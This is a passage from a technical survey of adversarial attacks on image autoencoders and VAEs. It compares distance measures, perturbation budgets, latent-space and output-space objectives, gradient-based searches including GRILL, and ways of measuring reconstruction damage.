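No distance has worked best in every experiment. Kuzina and colleagues compared the distance between means, the KL divergence in both directions and its symmetric version on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and found that none consistently gave the strongest attack. Ramanaik and colleagues tried Euclidean distance, Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity on several autoencoders. Cosine similarity worked best against DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder. They left out the symmetric KL divergence because it applies only to probability distributions, and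 some autoencoders produce codes that aren't distributions.

### The norm and the budget

Kuzina and colleagues (2022) used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on MNIST. With a budget of 0.2, each pixel value can change by up to 51 levels on a 0 to 255 scale, over six times the usual 8 levels in tests of CIFAR-10 classifiers. In an untargeted attack on the encoder of a standard VAE, raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the similarity between the attacked and normal reconstructions from 0.70 to 0.36.

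Camuto and colleagues capped the ℓ2 length of the perturbation at 10 in one experiment that included MNIST. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9, so a perturbation within this limit can erase the digit completely.

Budgets also vary between models within a single study. Ramanaik and colleagues chose theirs by trial to do damage without making the perturbation too visible, settling on ℓ∞ budgets of 0.025 to 0.05 for NVAE and 0.21 to 0.30 for DiffAE. Because these budgets differ, the damage to the two models can't be used to compare their robustness directly.

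### Earlier attacks in the same form

Kuzina and colleagues used their general form to classify the attacks in earlier papers:

| Attack | Part of the model, $f$ | Distance, $\Delta$ | Norm | Target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-space attack | Encoder | KL divergence | ℓ2 | Yes |
| Unsupervised encoder attack | Encoder | Symmetric KL divergence | ℓ2 | No |
| Targeted output attack | Encoder and decoder | Squared Euclidean distance | ℓ2 | Yes |
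| Maximum damage attack | Encoder and decoder | Squared Euclidean distance | ℓ2 | No |
| Projected gradient descent attack (used only in training) | Encoder | Wasserstein distance | ℓ∞ | No |
| Attack on a classifier of codes | Encoder and classifier | Cross-entropy | ℓ∞ | No |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two targeted attacks on different kinds of VAE. The unsupervised encoder attack comes from the 2021 paper by Kuzina and colleagues, and the maximum damage attack from Camuto and colleagues.

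The table makes the papers look more uniform than they are. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues penalised the size of the perturbation but set no fixed limit. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* replaced their penalty with an ℓ2 ball to make comparisons more consistent. The same penalty setting can produce a larger perturbation on one model than on another, so a difference in damage may reflect only the difference in size.

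The entry for the unsupervised encoder attack also differs from the original equation. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues started from the squared distance between the encoder's means, then replaced the encoder with its linear approximation around the image:

$$\|\mu(x+\varepsilon) - \mu(x)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \|J\varepsilon\|_2^2$$

Here $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that gives the rate at which each number in the mean code changes with each input value. It doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so the attacker has to compute it only once per image. The symmetric KL divergence was used to measure how far the codes had moved after the attack.

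### Why the attack needs a norm ball

The maximisation may have no solution if $\varepsilon$ is unlimited, which is why the untargeted trial by Kos and colleagues failed. If the perturbation is confined to a ball, the change in a continuous model's output has a maximum.

The limits on pixel values are far too loose to replace the ball. On a 0 to 1 scale, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 covers every possible image. When Kuzina and colleagues raised the budget as far as 1 on MNIST, their ordinary attack added increasing noise until the input was meaningless.

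The ball also stands in for the condition that a person must still recognise the altered input as a member of its original class. Kos and colleagues described this condition for classifiers, but it is hard to write as a formula. If the input itself has become a picture of something else, a changed output is no longer a mistake. When Kuzina and colleagues ran the attack designed to get past their defence, perturbations with large budgets turned a 4 into a 0 in one example and into a 9 in another. An autoencoder that receives the 0 and reconstructs a 0 is working correctly.

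A ball matches human perception only roughly. It can contain images that look clearly different from the original, such as one with a small white square added to a black area, and leave out images that look the same. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel may change many pixel values by large amounts, although few people would notice.

The visible effect of a given budget also depends on the kind of image. Kuzina and colleagues found that as the budget grew, the similarity between original and altered inputs fell faster for CelebA faces than for MNIST digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, faces already had a lot of visible noise, so the researchers limited the budget to 0.1 for faces and kept 0.2 for digits.

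Some researchers knowingly use visible perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) tested whether VAEs reconstruct the faces of some groups less reliably under attack, using 60 CelebA faces from each of four groups defined by age and gender. A very small perturbation budget could hide differences between the groups by leaving some faces undamaged, and a very large one could hide them by ruining every face. They chose perceptible perturbations between these extremes because autoencoders resist attack better than classifiers do. This is reasonable for comparing groups, but it can't show that an attacker could do the same damage unnoticed.

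They also normalised each altered image before giving it to the VAE. Otherwise the search might have found perturbations whose effect disappears with ordinary rescaling.

### Attacking the code or the output

Write $\phi$ for the encoder and $\psi$ for the decoder, so that the whole autoencoder is $\psi(\phi(x))$. In the notation of Ramanaik and colleagues, slightly simplified, the two main untargeted attacks are

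$$\text{latent-space:}\quad \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_p \le \delta} \Delta\big(\phi(x+\varepsilon),\, \phi(x)\big)$$

$$\text{output-space:}\quad \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_p \le \delta} \Delta\big(\psi(\phi(x+\varepsilon)),\, \psi(\phi(x))\big)$$

Both attacks change the input image and keep it within the same ball. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) study an attacker who instead changes the latent code directly, within a ball around that code. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) points out that such a limit does not correspond in any principled way to an ℓ∞ limit on pixels.

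The output-space attack maximises the damage that a user would see. The latent-space attack does not need access to the decoder, which Kuzina and colleagues note an attacker may not have. It also takes less computation. Ramanaik and colleagues ran no output-space attacks on NVAE or DiffAE because decoding was too computationally demanding.

The latent-space attack relies on the assumption that a code further from its usual value will give a worse reconstruction. A small linear model shows how this can fail. Suppose that an image has two values, and that the encoder and decoder multiply by

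$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The encoder doubles the first value and leaves the second unchanged. The decoder halves the first number in the code and triples the second. The whole autoencoder therefore leaves the first value unchanged and triples the second. It reconstructs inputs poorly, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

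| Attack | Perturbation | Change in the code | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-space | (0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Output-space | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.3) |

The latent-space attack changes only the first value, because the encoder amplifies changes to that value most. The decoder then halves the resulting change in the code. The output-space attack moves the code only half as far but changes the output three times as much. Someone who tested the model with only the latent-space attack would wrongly conclude that a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the output by no more than 0.1.

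The same reasoning applies approximately to a real autoencoder when the perturbation is small, with Jacobians in place of the matrices. With an ℓ2 ball and Euclidean distances, a latent-space attack looks for the direction that the encoder's Jacobian stretches most, while an output-space attack looks for the one that the product of the decoder's and encoder's Jacobians stretches most. The two directions coincide only if the decoder preserves enough of the change that the encoder magnifies.

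A small change in the code limits the change in the output. The decoder in the example has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so it can stretch a change in the code by a factor of at most 3. Perturbations in the ball move the code by at most 0.2, so they can change the output by at most 0.6. The true worst case is 0.3. But a large change in the code doesn't guarantee a large change in the output, because the decoder may shrink it.

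The result also depends on the norm. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can change both values by 0.1 at once. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1) is then the best choice for both attacks and changes the output by about 0.32. The best choices match because the matrices in this example keep the two values separate. When an encoder mixes its inputs, changes can reinforce or cancel each other, and the best perturbations for the two attacks may differ again.

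### What "maximum damage" means

Camuto and colleagues coined the term "maximum damage attack", but later papers use it for different objectives. In the table, $g$ is the decoder, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation, and $\eta$ is random noise. The codes $z_\varepsilon$ and $z_0$ are samples from the encoder's distributions for the altered and original images.

| Paper | Quantity to maximise | Ball |
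|---|---|---|
| Camuto and colleagues | $\lVert g(\mu(x+\varepsilon) + \eta\,\sigma(x+\varepsilon)) - g(\mu(x)) \rVert_2$ | None in the equation; a cap on length in the experiments |
| *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* | $\lVert g(z_\varepsilon) - g(z_0) \rVert_2$ | ℓ2 |
| Ramanaik and colleagues (2024) | $\lVert q(z \mid x+\varepsilon) - q(z \mid x) \rVert_2$ | ℓ∞ |
| Ramanaik and colleagues (2025) | Distance between codes × distance between outputs | Any ℓp; ℓ∞ in the experiments |

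Camuto and colleagues describe their attack as maximising the distance between the reconstruction and the original image. However, their equation uses the distance from the clean reconstruction, which the model produces from the unaltered image.

These objectives can favour different perturbations. For example, a model might reconstruct a pixel of value 0.5 as 0.4 when there is no attack. One perturbation lowers the reconstructed value to 0.3, and another raises it to 0.6. The first produces the larger error relative to the original image (0.2 compared with 0.1), but the second produces the larger change from the clean reconstruction (also 0.2 compared with 0.1). Using the original image as the reference mixes the model's ordinary errors with the effect of the attack, and can favour a perturbation that only exaggerates an existing error.

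*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* also measures distance from a clean reconstruction, but draws that reconstruction at random. Camuto and colleagues instead decode the mean code for the original image, so only the attacked reconstruction contains random noise. This difference affects the reported damage. Suppose noise gives a reconstructed pixel a standard deviation of 0.1 around the value decoded from the mean code, and an attack shifts that value by 0.1. The average squared distance is 0.02 if only the attacked reconstruction is noisy and 0.03 if both are. Even without an attack, these averages are 0.01 and 0.02.

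The 2024 attack by Ramanaik and colleagues is a latent-space attack, although they cite the attack on reconstructions by Camuto and colleagues as its source. Their search maximised the change in the code, which they expected would also spoil the reconstruction, but their results report the damage to the output. If the decoder shrinks the largest changes in the code, as in the linear example, the reported damage can be well below the maximum possible.

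In the 2025 paper, Ramanaik and colleagues multiply the distance between the codes by the distance between the outputs. In the linear example with the ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation for this product is about (0.063, 0.078), which changes the output by about 0.24. The latent-space attack changes it by 0.1 and the output-space attack by 0.3, so the product is not a better definition of damage. Ramanaik and colleagues designed it for deep networks in which the gradient nearly vanishes as it passes back through the decoder, because a search on the output alone can then stall before reaching the worst point.

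## How is the worst perturbation found, and why can the search fail?

If the attack budget is small enough, an attacker can find the worst perturbation almost exactly with linear algebra. For larger budgets, the attacker has to search by gradient ascent. This search can stop at a perturbation that does far less damage than the worst one the budget allows, which makes the model appear more robust than it is.

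### The best direction for a small perturbation

Over a short enough distance, a smooth model behaves almost like a linear one. If $f$ is the part of the model under attack and $J$ is its Jacobian at the image $x$, then

$$f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x) \approx J\varepsilon$$

The error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so halving the perturbation cuts the error to about a quarter. With an ℓ2 budget $\delta$ and Euclidean distance between outputs, the attacker's problem becomes

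$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \delta} \|J\varepsilon\|_2$$

The singular value decomposition solves this problem. It describes a matrix by a set of perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the right singular vectors, and a stretching factor for each, the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$. If the perturbation has a component $c_i$ along each direction $v_i$, then

$$\|J\varepsilon\|_2^2 = \sum_i s_i^2 c_i^2 \;\le\; s_1^2 \sum_i c_i^2 \;\le\; s_1^2 \delta^2$$

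The perturbation reaches this limit when it lies entirely along $v_1$. The best choice is therefore $\delta v_1$, which changes the output by about $\delta s_1$. In the linear approximation, $-\delta v_1$ changes the output by the same amount.

In the earlier linear example, the encoder multiplies the two input values by 2 and 1, so its top direction is (1, 0) and its largest singular value is 2. The whole autoencoder multiplies them by 1 and 3, so its top direction is (0, 1) and its largest singular value is 3. With a budget of 0.1, the formula gives the same changes as before, 0.2 in the code and 0.3 in the output.

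The decomposition also helps to explain why random noise is such a weak attack. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues attacked a VAE that turned each 784-pixel Fashion-MNIST image into a code of 128 numbers. The encoder's Jacobian has at most 128 non-zero singular values, so at least 656 of the 784 perpendicular directions have no first-order effect on the mean code. Most of the random noise lies along those directions. Even if the encoder stretched the other 128 directions equally, noise would typically move the code only about 40% as far as the best perturbation of the same length.

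An ℓ∞ budget makes even the linear problem hard. The largest change occurs at a corner of the ball, where every pixel moves up or down by the full budget. If the model had a single output, the attacker could find the best corner from the signs of the derivatives, as in the fast gradient sign method. With many outputs, the signs that change one output the most may not do so for another. An image of 784 pixels has $2^{784}$ corners, and no known efficient method always finds the best one.

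### The pullback metric

The same ℓ2 solution has a geometric form, which Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, used to attack VAEs and to score their robustness. They measure the distance between two nearby images by how far apart the encoder places their codes. For a small perturbation, the squared distance is

$$\varepsilon^\top G\,\varepsilon, \qquad G = J^\top J$$

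The matrix $G$ is called the pullback metric because it carries distances between codes back to the images. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of $J$, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. The best perturbation therefore lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

A VAE's encoder outputs a standard deviation as well as a mean. Averaging over the random noise in the code cancels the cross terms and leaves

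$$\hat{G} = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. The 2021 formula of Kuzina and colleagues has only the first term, which accounted for most of the damage in the experiment by Camuto and colleagues.

The decoder can enter the metric too. If $J_f$ and $J_g$ are the Jacobians of the encoder and the decoder, the metric becomes

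$$J_f^\top \big(J_g^\top J_g\big) J_f = (J_g J_f)^\top (J_g J_f)$$

This is the metric for the whole autoencoder, and its top eigenvector solves the output-space attack for small perturbations. The same calculation without the decoder's part solves the latent-space attack. In the linear example, the two metrics are diag(1, 9) and diag(4, 1), so their top eigenvectors differ. Khan and Storkey's main experiments leave the decoder out.

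They tested a single step along the top eigenvector on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. At a step size of about 0.52, the inputs looked almost unchanged but their reconstructions differed markedly from the originals. At 0.74, the reconstructions were much worse. However, their formula multiplies the eigenvector by the eigenvalue as well as the step size, so the same step size produces a longer perturbation on a more sensitive model. This exaggerates the difference between models.

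Khan and Storkey also proposed two scores. One, the spectral radius, is the largest eigenvalue of the metric, and a lower value means a more robust model. If it is 9 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.1, the largest first-order change is $0.1 \times \sqrt{9} = 0.3$. To test the score, they trained β-VAEs with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. As β rose, the average spectral radius fell and it took larger steps to spoil the reconstructions.

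However, the spectral radius depends on the scale of the code. Halving every number in the code and changing the decoder's first layer to compensate leaves the reconstructions the same but cuts the encoder's spectral radius to a quarter. Raising β pushes codes towards the origin, so part of the accompanying fall in spectral radius may come from this shrinking. Including the decoder in the metric removes the dependence on scale.

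The other score is the von Neumann entropy, $-\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues. Khan and Storkey interpret a high value as a sign that a few directions dominate. But when the eigenvalues add up to 1, entropy is lower if a few of them dominate. For example, two equal eigenvalues of 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Without that normalisation, the score also changes with the overall size of the eigenvalues. The spectral radius is easier to interpret.

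### Why the search needs a random start

The linear solution can pick the wrong direction when the budget is larger. Suppose a perturbation of length $r$ changes the output by $r$ in one direction and by $0.5r + 10r^2$ in another. The linear solution picks the first direction, which is better only for $r$ below 0.05. At $r = 0.1$, the first direction changes the output by 0.1 and the second by 0.15. An attacker with a realistic budget therefore recomputes the gradient after each step and projects the perturbation back into the ball, as in projected gradient ascent on classifiers.

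This search has a difficulty at its starting point that an ordinary attack on a classifier does not. Write the squared distance as

$$D(\varepsilon) = \|f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)\|_2^2$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla D(\varepsilon) = 2\,J_{x+\varepsilon}^\top \big[f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)\big]$$

where $J_{x+\varepsilon}$ is the Jacobian at the altered image. At the clean image the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero as well. The clean image is a minimum of the objective, and a search that starts exactly there never moves. The KL divergence has the same problem, since it is zero for identical distributions and can't go lower. Plain Euclidean distance has a sharp point at zero, where its gradient is undefined.

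An untargeted attack on an autoencoder starts from a small random perturbation because its loss has zero gradient at the clean image. A classifier's loss usually has a nonzero gradient there because it compares the output with a label. The same is true of a targeted attack on an autoencoder, since the clean output differs from the target.

Close to the clean image, the gradient is approximately $2J^\top J\varepsilon$. One step of size $\alpha$ therefore multiplies the perturbation's component along each singular direction by $1 + 2\alpha s_i^2$. With the linear encoder and $\alpha = 0.1$, each step multiplies the first component by 1.8 and the second by 1.2. If the two start equal, the first is about 58 times the second after ten steps. This is essentially the power method, a standard way to compute a matrix's top singular vector. A search that started exactly along the second direction would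 stay there, but a random start is very unlikely to lie exactly along that direction.

Different starts can still lead to different perturbations. Even in the linear case, a search may end at $\delta v_1$ or $-\delta v_1$, and curvature can create more local maxima. Kuzina and colleagues searched six times for each of 50 Fashion-MNIST images because they noticed that the starting point affected the result. They averaged their measurements over all 300 altered images, which describes a typical search. An estimate of the worst case would keep only the most damaging of the six results for each image.

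### When the gradient nearly vanishes

A random start does not help much if the gradient is then too weak to follow. To compute the gradient of the output distance, the attacker passes a signal backwards from the output to the input:

$$\nabla_x D = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_n^\top\, g$$

Here $J_1$ to $J_n$ are the Jacobians of the layers, and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the output. Each layer scales parts of the signal by its singular values. A layer with singular values of 5 and 0.001, for example, can turn a signal of (1, 1) into (5, 0.001).

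The condition number of a layer is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, here 5,000. A layer with a very large condition number is ill-conditioned. Ramanaik and colleagues (2025) argue that ill-conditioned layers are common in autoencoders. An encoder compresses its input, so some input directions must have no first-order effect on the code, and training can push other singular values towards zero. Earlier work on robustness focused on limiting the largest singular values, as the penalty in NVAE does. The smallest values also matter because they affect whether an attacker can find the worst perturbation.

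A layer with small singular values shrinks a change on the forward pass by the same factor as it shrinks the gradient on the backward pass. In a linear model, a tiny gradient therefore correctly indicates that the output will hardly change, so small singular values alone do not make the search miss a weakness. The gradient becomes misleading when the model is nonlinear and a flat region leads to a steep one.

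A model with a single input value can illustrate this. Let the normal input be $x = 0$ and the code be $z = 2x$, and let the decoder output

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(40z - 20)}}$$

The curve is almost flat near $z = 0$ and rises steeply around $z = 0.5$. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can raise $z$ to 1, which changes the output from almost 0 to almost 1. But the slope of the output at the clean input is about $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Starting from $x = 0.001$ with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent on the output needs around 700,000 steps to reach the steep part. After 1,000 steps, the output has changed by less than a billionth, so the model looks robust. Gradient ascent on the code reaches the edge of the ball in three steps, because the code's gradient is 2 everywhere.

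The optimiser affects how quickly the search crosses the flat region. Steps of 0.1 based only on the gradient's sign would cross it quickly, because they don't shrink with the gradient. Adam, which Ramanaik and colleagues used, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, typically $10^{-8}$. It would move at almost full speed in the example, but with a gradient of $10^{-10}$ its steps would shrink to about 1% of their normal length.

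Rescaling can't recover information already lost to rounding. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if one part of the backpropagated gradient is a hundred million times smaller than another, adding the two erases the smaller one. The optimiser then follows only the larger part, even if the smaller one points towards the worst perturbation.

### How GRILL adds signals from inside the network

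Ramanaik and colleagues give the search other signals to follow. They called their method ALMA in the first version of the paper, in May 2025, and GRILL in the June 2026 revision, short for Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers. The simplest version multiplies the change in the code, $D_{\text{code}}$, by the change in the output, $D_{\text{out}}$. By the product rule, the gradient is

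$$\nabla(D_{\text{code}} D_{\text{out}}) = D_{\text{code}}\,\nabla D_{\text{out}} + D_{\text{out}}\,\nabla D_{\text{code}}$$

Suppose the search has reached a plateau where the output distance is 0.3 and its gradient is $10^{-7}$, while the code distance is 0.5 and its gradient is 2. The first term, the output gradient times the code distance, is $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The second term, the output distance times the code gradient, is 0.6, so the search keeps moving.

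The product does not always give a stronger gradient. In the one-value example at $x = 0.001$, the output has barely changed, so both terms of the product's gradient are close to $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$, and their sum is far smaller than the gradient of the output distance alone. The product can compensate for a flat output only if the output has already moved or the optimiser rescales the gradient.

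This version also assumes that the gradient passes easily through the encoder. GRILL drops that assumption by using every layer. In a network with $n$ layers, let $D_k$ be the distance between the outputs of layer $k$ for the altered and original images. Any point between two layers can serve as the boundary between an "encoder" and a "decoder". Adding up the products for all these boundaries gives

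$$L_{\text{GRILL}} = D_{\text{out}} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_k$$

since the final output is the same wherever the boundary lies. A network with four layers, for example, has the objective $D_{\text{out}}(D_1 + D_2 + D_3)$. The gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{GRILL}} = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_k\Big)\nabla D_{\text{out}} + D_{\text{out}} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \nabla D_k$$

If an ill-conditioned layer blocks the signal from the output, the layers before it can still provide a gradient.

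Ramanaik and colleagues explain the advantage over simply adding up the layer distances by pointing to the last term, where the output distance scales the gradients from inside the network. But multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its direction, and Adam largely cancels changes in its length. If the output gradient vanished completely, GRILL would push a single image in the same direction as the plain sum of layer distances. A better explanation comes from dividing the gradient by the objective:

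$$\frac{\nabla L_{\text{GRILL}}}{L_{\text{GRILL}}} = \frac{\nabla D_{\text{out}}}{D_{\text{out}}} + \frac{\sum_k \nabla D_k}{\sum_k D_k}$$

Each term is now a distance's rate of growth relative to its current value, so a weak output gradient can still influence the direction if the output distance is also small. In a plain sum of all the distances, including the output's, the terms with the largest gradients would outweigh it.

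### One perturbation for many images

Ramanaik and colleagues used GRILL mainly to find universal perturbations, which are single perturbations meant to work on many inputs. For small perturbations, squared distances and an ℓ2 budget, the best universal perturbation lies along the top eigenvector of the sum of the images' pullback metrics. It can have a much smaller effect than perturbations tailored to each image. For example, if two images have the metrics diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4), tailored perturbations of length 1 give each a squared change of 4, while any shared perturbation of that length gives an average of 2.5.

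Their algorithm searches within an ℓ∞ ball of radius $c$ as follows:

1. Fill the perturbation with random values much smaller than $c$.
2. Add it to every image in a batch.
3. Run the altered and original images through the model. For each layer and for the output, add up the distances over the batch.
4. Multiply the output total by the sum of the layer totals.
5. Compute the gradient with respect to the shared perturbation and take one step with Adam.
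6. Clip every value to the range from $-c$ to $c$, then move on to the next batch.

The search makes repeated passes through the test set, so the resulting damage is not evidence that the perturbation would work equally well on new images. Comparing attacks is still fair if they all search the same images.

### Results on five autoencoders

Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL with output-space and latent-space attacks on five undefended autoencoders. The experiments on β-VAE, TC-VAE and NVAE used CelebA faces. TC-VAE is a VAE variant that discourages statistical dependence between the dimensions of the code. The DiffAE experiments used FFHQ, another collection of face photographs. The fifth model was a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Its experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. The researchers also tried GRILL on two models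 that answer questions about images.

The experiments used Euclidean distance, Wasserstein distance or cosine similarity to guide the search, but always measured the damage as the Euclidean change in the output, with 2,000 samples for each configuration. They also estimated the singular values of the layers' weights. The table gives GRILL's gain in output change over the competing attacks.

| Model | ℓ∞ budgets | Ill-conditioning | GRILL's gain |
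|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.04 to 0.07 | Mild | Little or none |
| TC-VAE | 0.04 to 0.07 | Mild | Up to 12.66% |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.05 to 0.09 | Mild | Little or none |
| NVAE | 0.025 to 0.05 | Severe, in many layers | 38.11% to 56.66% |
| DiffAE | 0.21 to 0.30 | Severe, in the encoder's last layer | 13.89% to 16.31% |

On NVAE, GRILL beat the latent-space attack with all three distances. On DiffAE, the version with cosine similarity performed best at every budget. The pattern broadly fits the vanishing-gradient explanation, since the gains were largest on NVAE, where ill-conditioning was most widespread. TC-VAE is an exception, and five models are too few to establish a relationship. The singular values of the weights are only an indirect measure, because the gradient depends on the Jacobians at the attacked image.

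The gradients provide more direct evidence. On NVAE and DiffAE, the competing attacks' gradients stayed concentrated near zero throughout the search, while GRILL's were larger and more spread out. The larger size is weak evidence, because multiplying distances changes the scale of the objective. But GRILL's gradients also had lower kurtosis, a measure of how sharply peaked and long-tailed a distribution is. Scale alone can't explain this difference, because multiplying every gradient by the same number leaves kurtosis unchanged. The competing searches also levelled off earlier, which suggests that running them for longer would not have closed the gap.

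Other tests varied the objective. Removing the output term and keeping only the sum over layers weakened the attack on both models, especially NVAE. Using more of the boundaries between layers, from 30% to all of them, steadily increased the damage to NVAE. Giving less weight to the most ill-conditioned boundaries also improved the search on NVAE.

GRILL and the latent-space attack used the same amount of computation per step, about $1.73 \times 10^{11}$ arithmetic operations on NVAE and $1.40 \times 10^{11}$ on DiffAE. The counts match because Ramanaik and colleagues ran both attacks through the encoder alone on these models. This seems inconsistent with GRILL's formula, whose output term requires a decoder. It also means that the two largest sets of gains come from searches that apparently did not use the decoded image.

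GRILL also found perturbations for single images that damaged NVAE and DiffAE more than other attacks did. The DiffAE examples used a budget of 0.08, well below the 0.21 to 0.30 of the universal attacks. At budgets this low, the latent-space attack often did not noticeably change the reconstruction.

### How a different objective can do more damage

No perturbation in the ball can change the output more than the exact solution of the output-space attack. If GRILL changes the output more than an output-space attack does, the output-space search must have failed to find the worst perturbation. The clearest case is TC-VAE, where GRILL did up to 12.66% more damage than the output-space attack with Euclidean distance, even though that attack maximised the same quantity that Ramanaik and colleagues used to measure damage. Vanishing gradients may not explain this failure, because TC-VAE is only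 mildly ill-conditioned. Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that GRILL has benefits beyond restoring weak gradients.

The gains on NVAE and DiffAE are harder to interpret because the competing attack maximised the change in the code. As the linear example showed, such an attack can fall well short of the greatest possible damage even if its search is perfect. GRILL's gains could therefore come from better gradients, from an objective more closely tied to the output, or from both. Measuring the change in the code would help separate these explanations. If GRILL's perturbation also moved the code further than the latent-space attack did, the latent-space search must have failed to find the largest change in the code.

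The product has a cost when the search is easy. In the linear example, let $u$ be the share of the squared ℓ2 budget spent on the first input value. The squared product of the two distances is then proportional to

$$(1 + 3u)(9 - 8u)$$

which is largest at $u = 19/48$, or about 0.40. This gives the perturbation found earlier, which changes the output by 0.24 instead of 0.30. Even a perfect search on the product therefore gives up a fifth of the possible damage.

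An attacker could avoid this loss by using the product to leave flat regions and then switching to the output distance alone. In the linear example, the second stage would recover the full 0.30. On NVAE and DiffAE, that stage would require running the decoder at every step, and Ramanaik and colleagues left out the output-space attack because this takes so much computation.

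## How much change in the output counts as damage?

Researchers judge an untargeted attack by comparing the model's reconstructions of the original and altered images. These always differ a little, and in a VAE they would differ even without an attack, because the code contains random noise. With a classifier, researchers can count successful attacks, because the label either changes or stays the same. Reconstructions change by degree, so researchers use other measures of success, which can lead to different conclusions about which attacks work and which models are robust.

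### Choosing a threshold

One option is to decide in advance how much distortion counts as success. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) takes this approach for systems that transmit images as learned codes. The attacker looks for the weakest interference $s$ that pushes the distortion $D$ of the received image above a chosen level $D^*$:

$$\min_{s} \; \|s\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(D^* - D,\, -\kappa\big)$$

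The first term keeps the interference weak. The second rewards distortion until it exceeds the threshold by a margin $\kappa$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. The published equation has $D - D^*$, which would reward low distortion, so the sign is probably a misprint. The result is a minimum attack power for each system. The r-robustness of Camuto and colleagues also depends on a chosen distance, $r$, between outputs.

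The choice of threshold can change which of two models looks more robust. Suppose that as the perturbation grows, model A's distortion rises quickly to 5 and then levels off, while model B's rises slowly to 10. Model A looks weaker with a threshold of 4, but model B looks weaker with a threshold of 6, because no attack on model A ever reaches it.

### Plotting distortion against distortion

Tabacof and colleagues avoided setting a threshold by plotting the results for many perturbation sizes. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues named these graphs distortion–distortion plots. The horizontal axis gives the size of the perturbation, from 0 for no change to 1 for a change large enough to turn the original image into the target. The vertical axis gives the distance between the attacked reconstruction and the target, scaled so that 1 is the distance before the attack and 0 is the distance between the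 target and the model's own reconstruction of it. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared autoencoders by the area under the curve, multiplied by 100.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues averaged 128 attempts for each point to reduce the effect of a VAE's random noise. They also tried scoring models by the slope of a fitted line, but the area matched their own visual impressions better.

The area under the curve can hide differences at small perturbations. If one model's curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grows from 0 to 0.4, the area is 0.2. If another model's curve drops almost at once to 0.2 and stays there until the perturbation reaches 1, the area is also about 0.2, but the second model is much easier to attack with a faint perturbation.

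The vertical axis also requires a target. For untargeted attacks, Kuzina and colleagues (2022) plotted the similarity between the normal and attacked reconstructions for ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. The curve shows how damage grows with the budget, but no point on it marks a complete success.

### Reading success from a classifier

Kos and colleagues used a classifier of latent codes to judge their attacks automatically. They reconstructed the altered image, encoded the reconstruction, and classified the new code. They calculated one success rate for attacks that produced any label other than the original image's true label, which is the only rate needed for an untargeted attack, and another for attacks that produced the label the attacker wanted.

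The second pass through the encoder helps because an altered image's code can fool the classifier even when the decoder still produces the right digit. This pass improved the classifier's accuracy on attacked images by 60% on average.

These success rates only work for images with natural classes, and they measure only changes of class. A 7 that becomes badly blurred but is still labelled 7 counts as undamaged. When the comparison is with the true label, some of the model's ordinary mistakes also count as successful attacks.

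Kuzina and colleagues (2022) measured adversarial accuracy by training a linear classifier on the latent codes, attacking it, and counting the images whose predicted class stayed the same. This measure excludes the decoder. It suits a system that uses the codes for classification, but its results can differ greatly from those of a comparison of reconstructions. On ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits, their defence raised the similarity between normal and attacked reconstructions from 0.36 to 0.96 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, where a similarity of 1 means identical. Adversarial accuracy for the digits rose only from 4% to 16%.

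Part of this gap arises because one attack targeted the encoder and the other targeted the classifier. The defence also cut classification accuracy on the digits from 100% to 42% without any attack.

### Pixel distance and structural similarity

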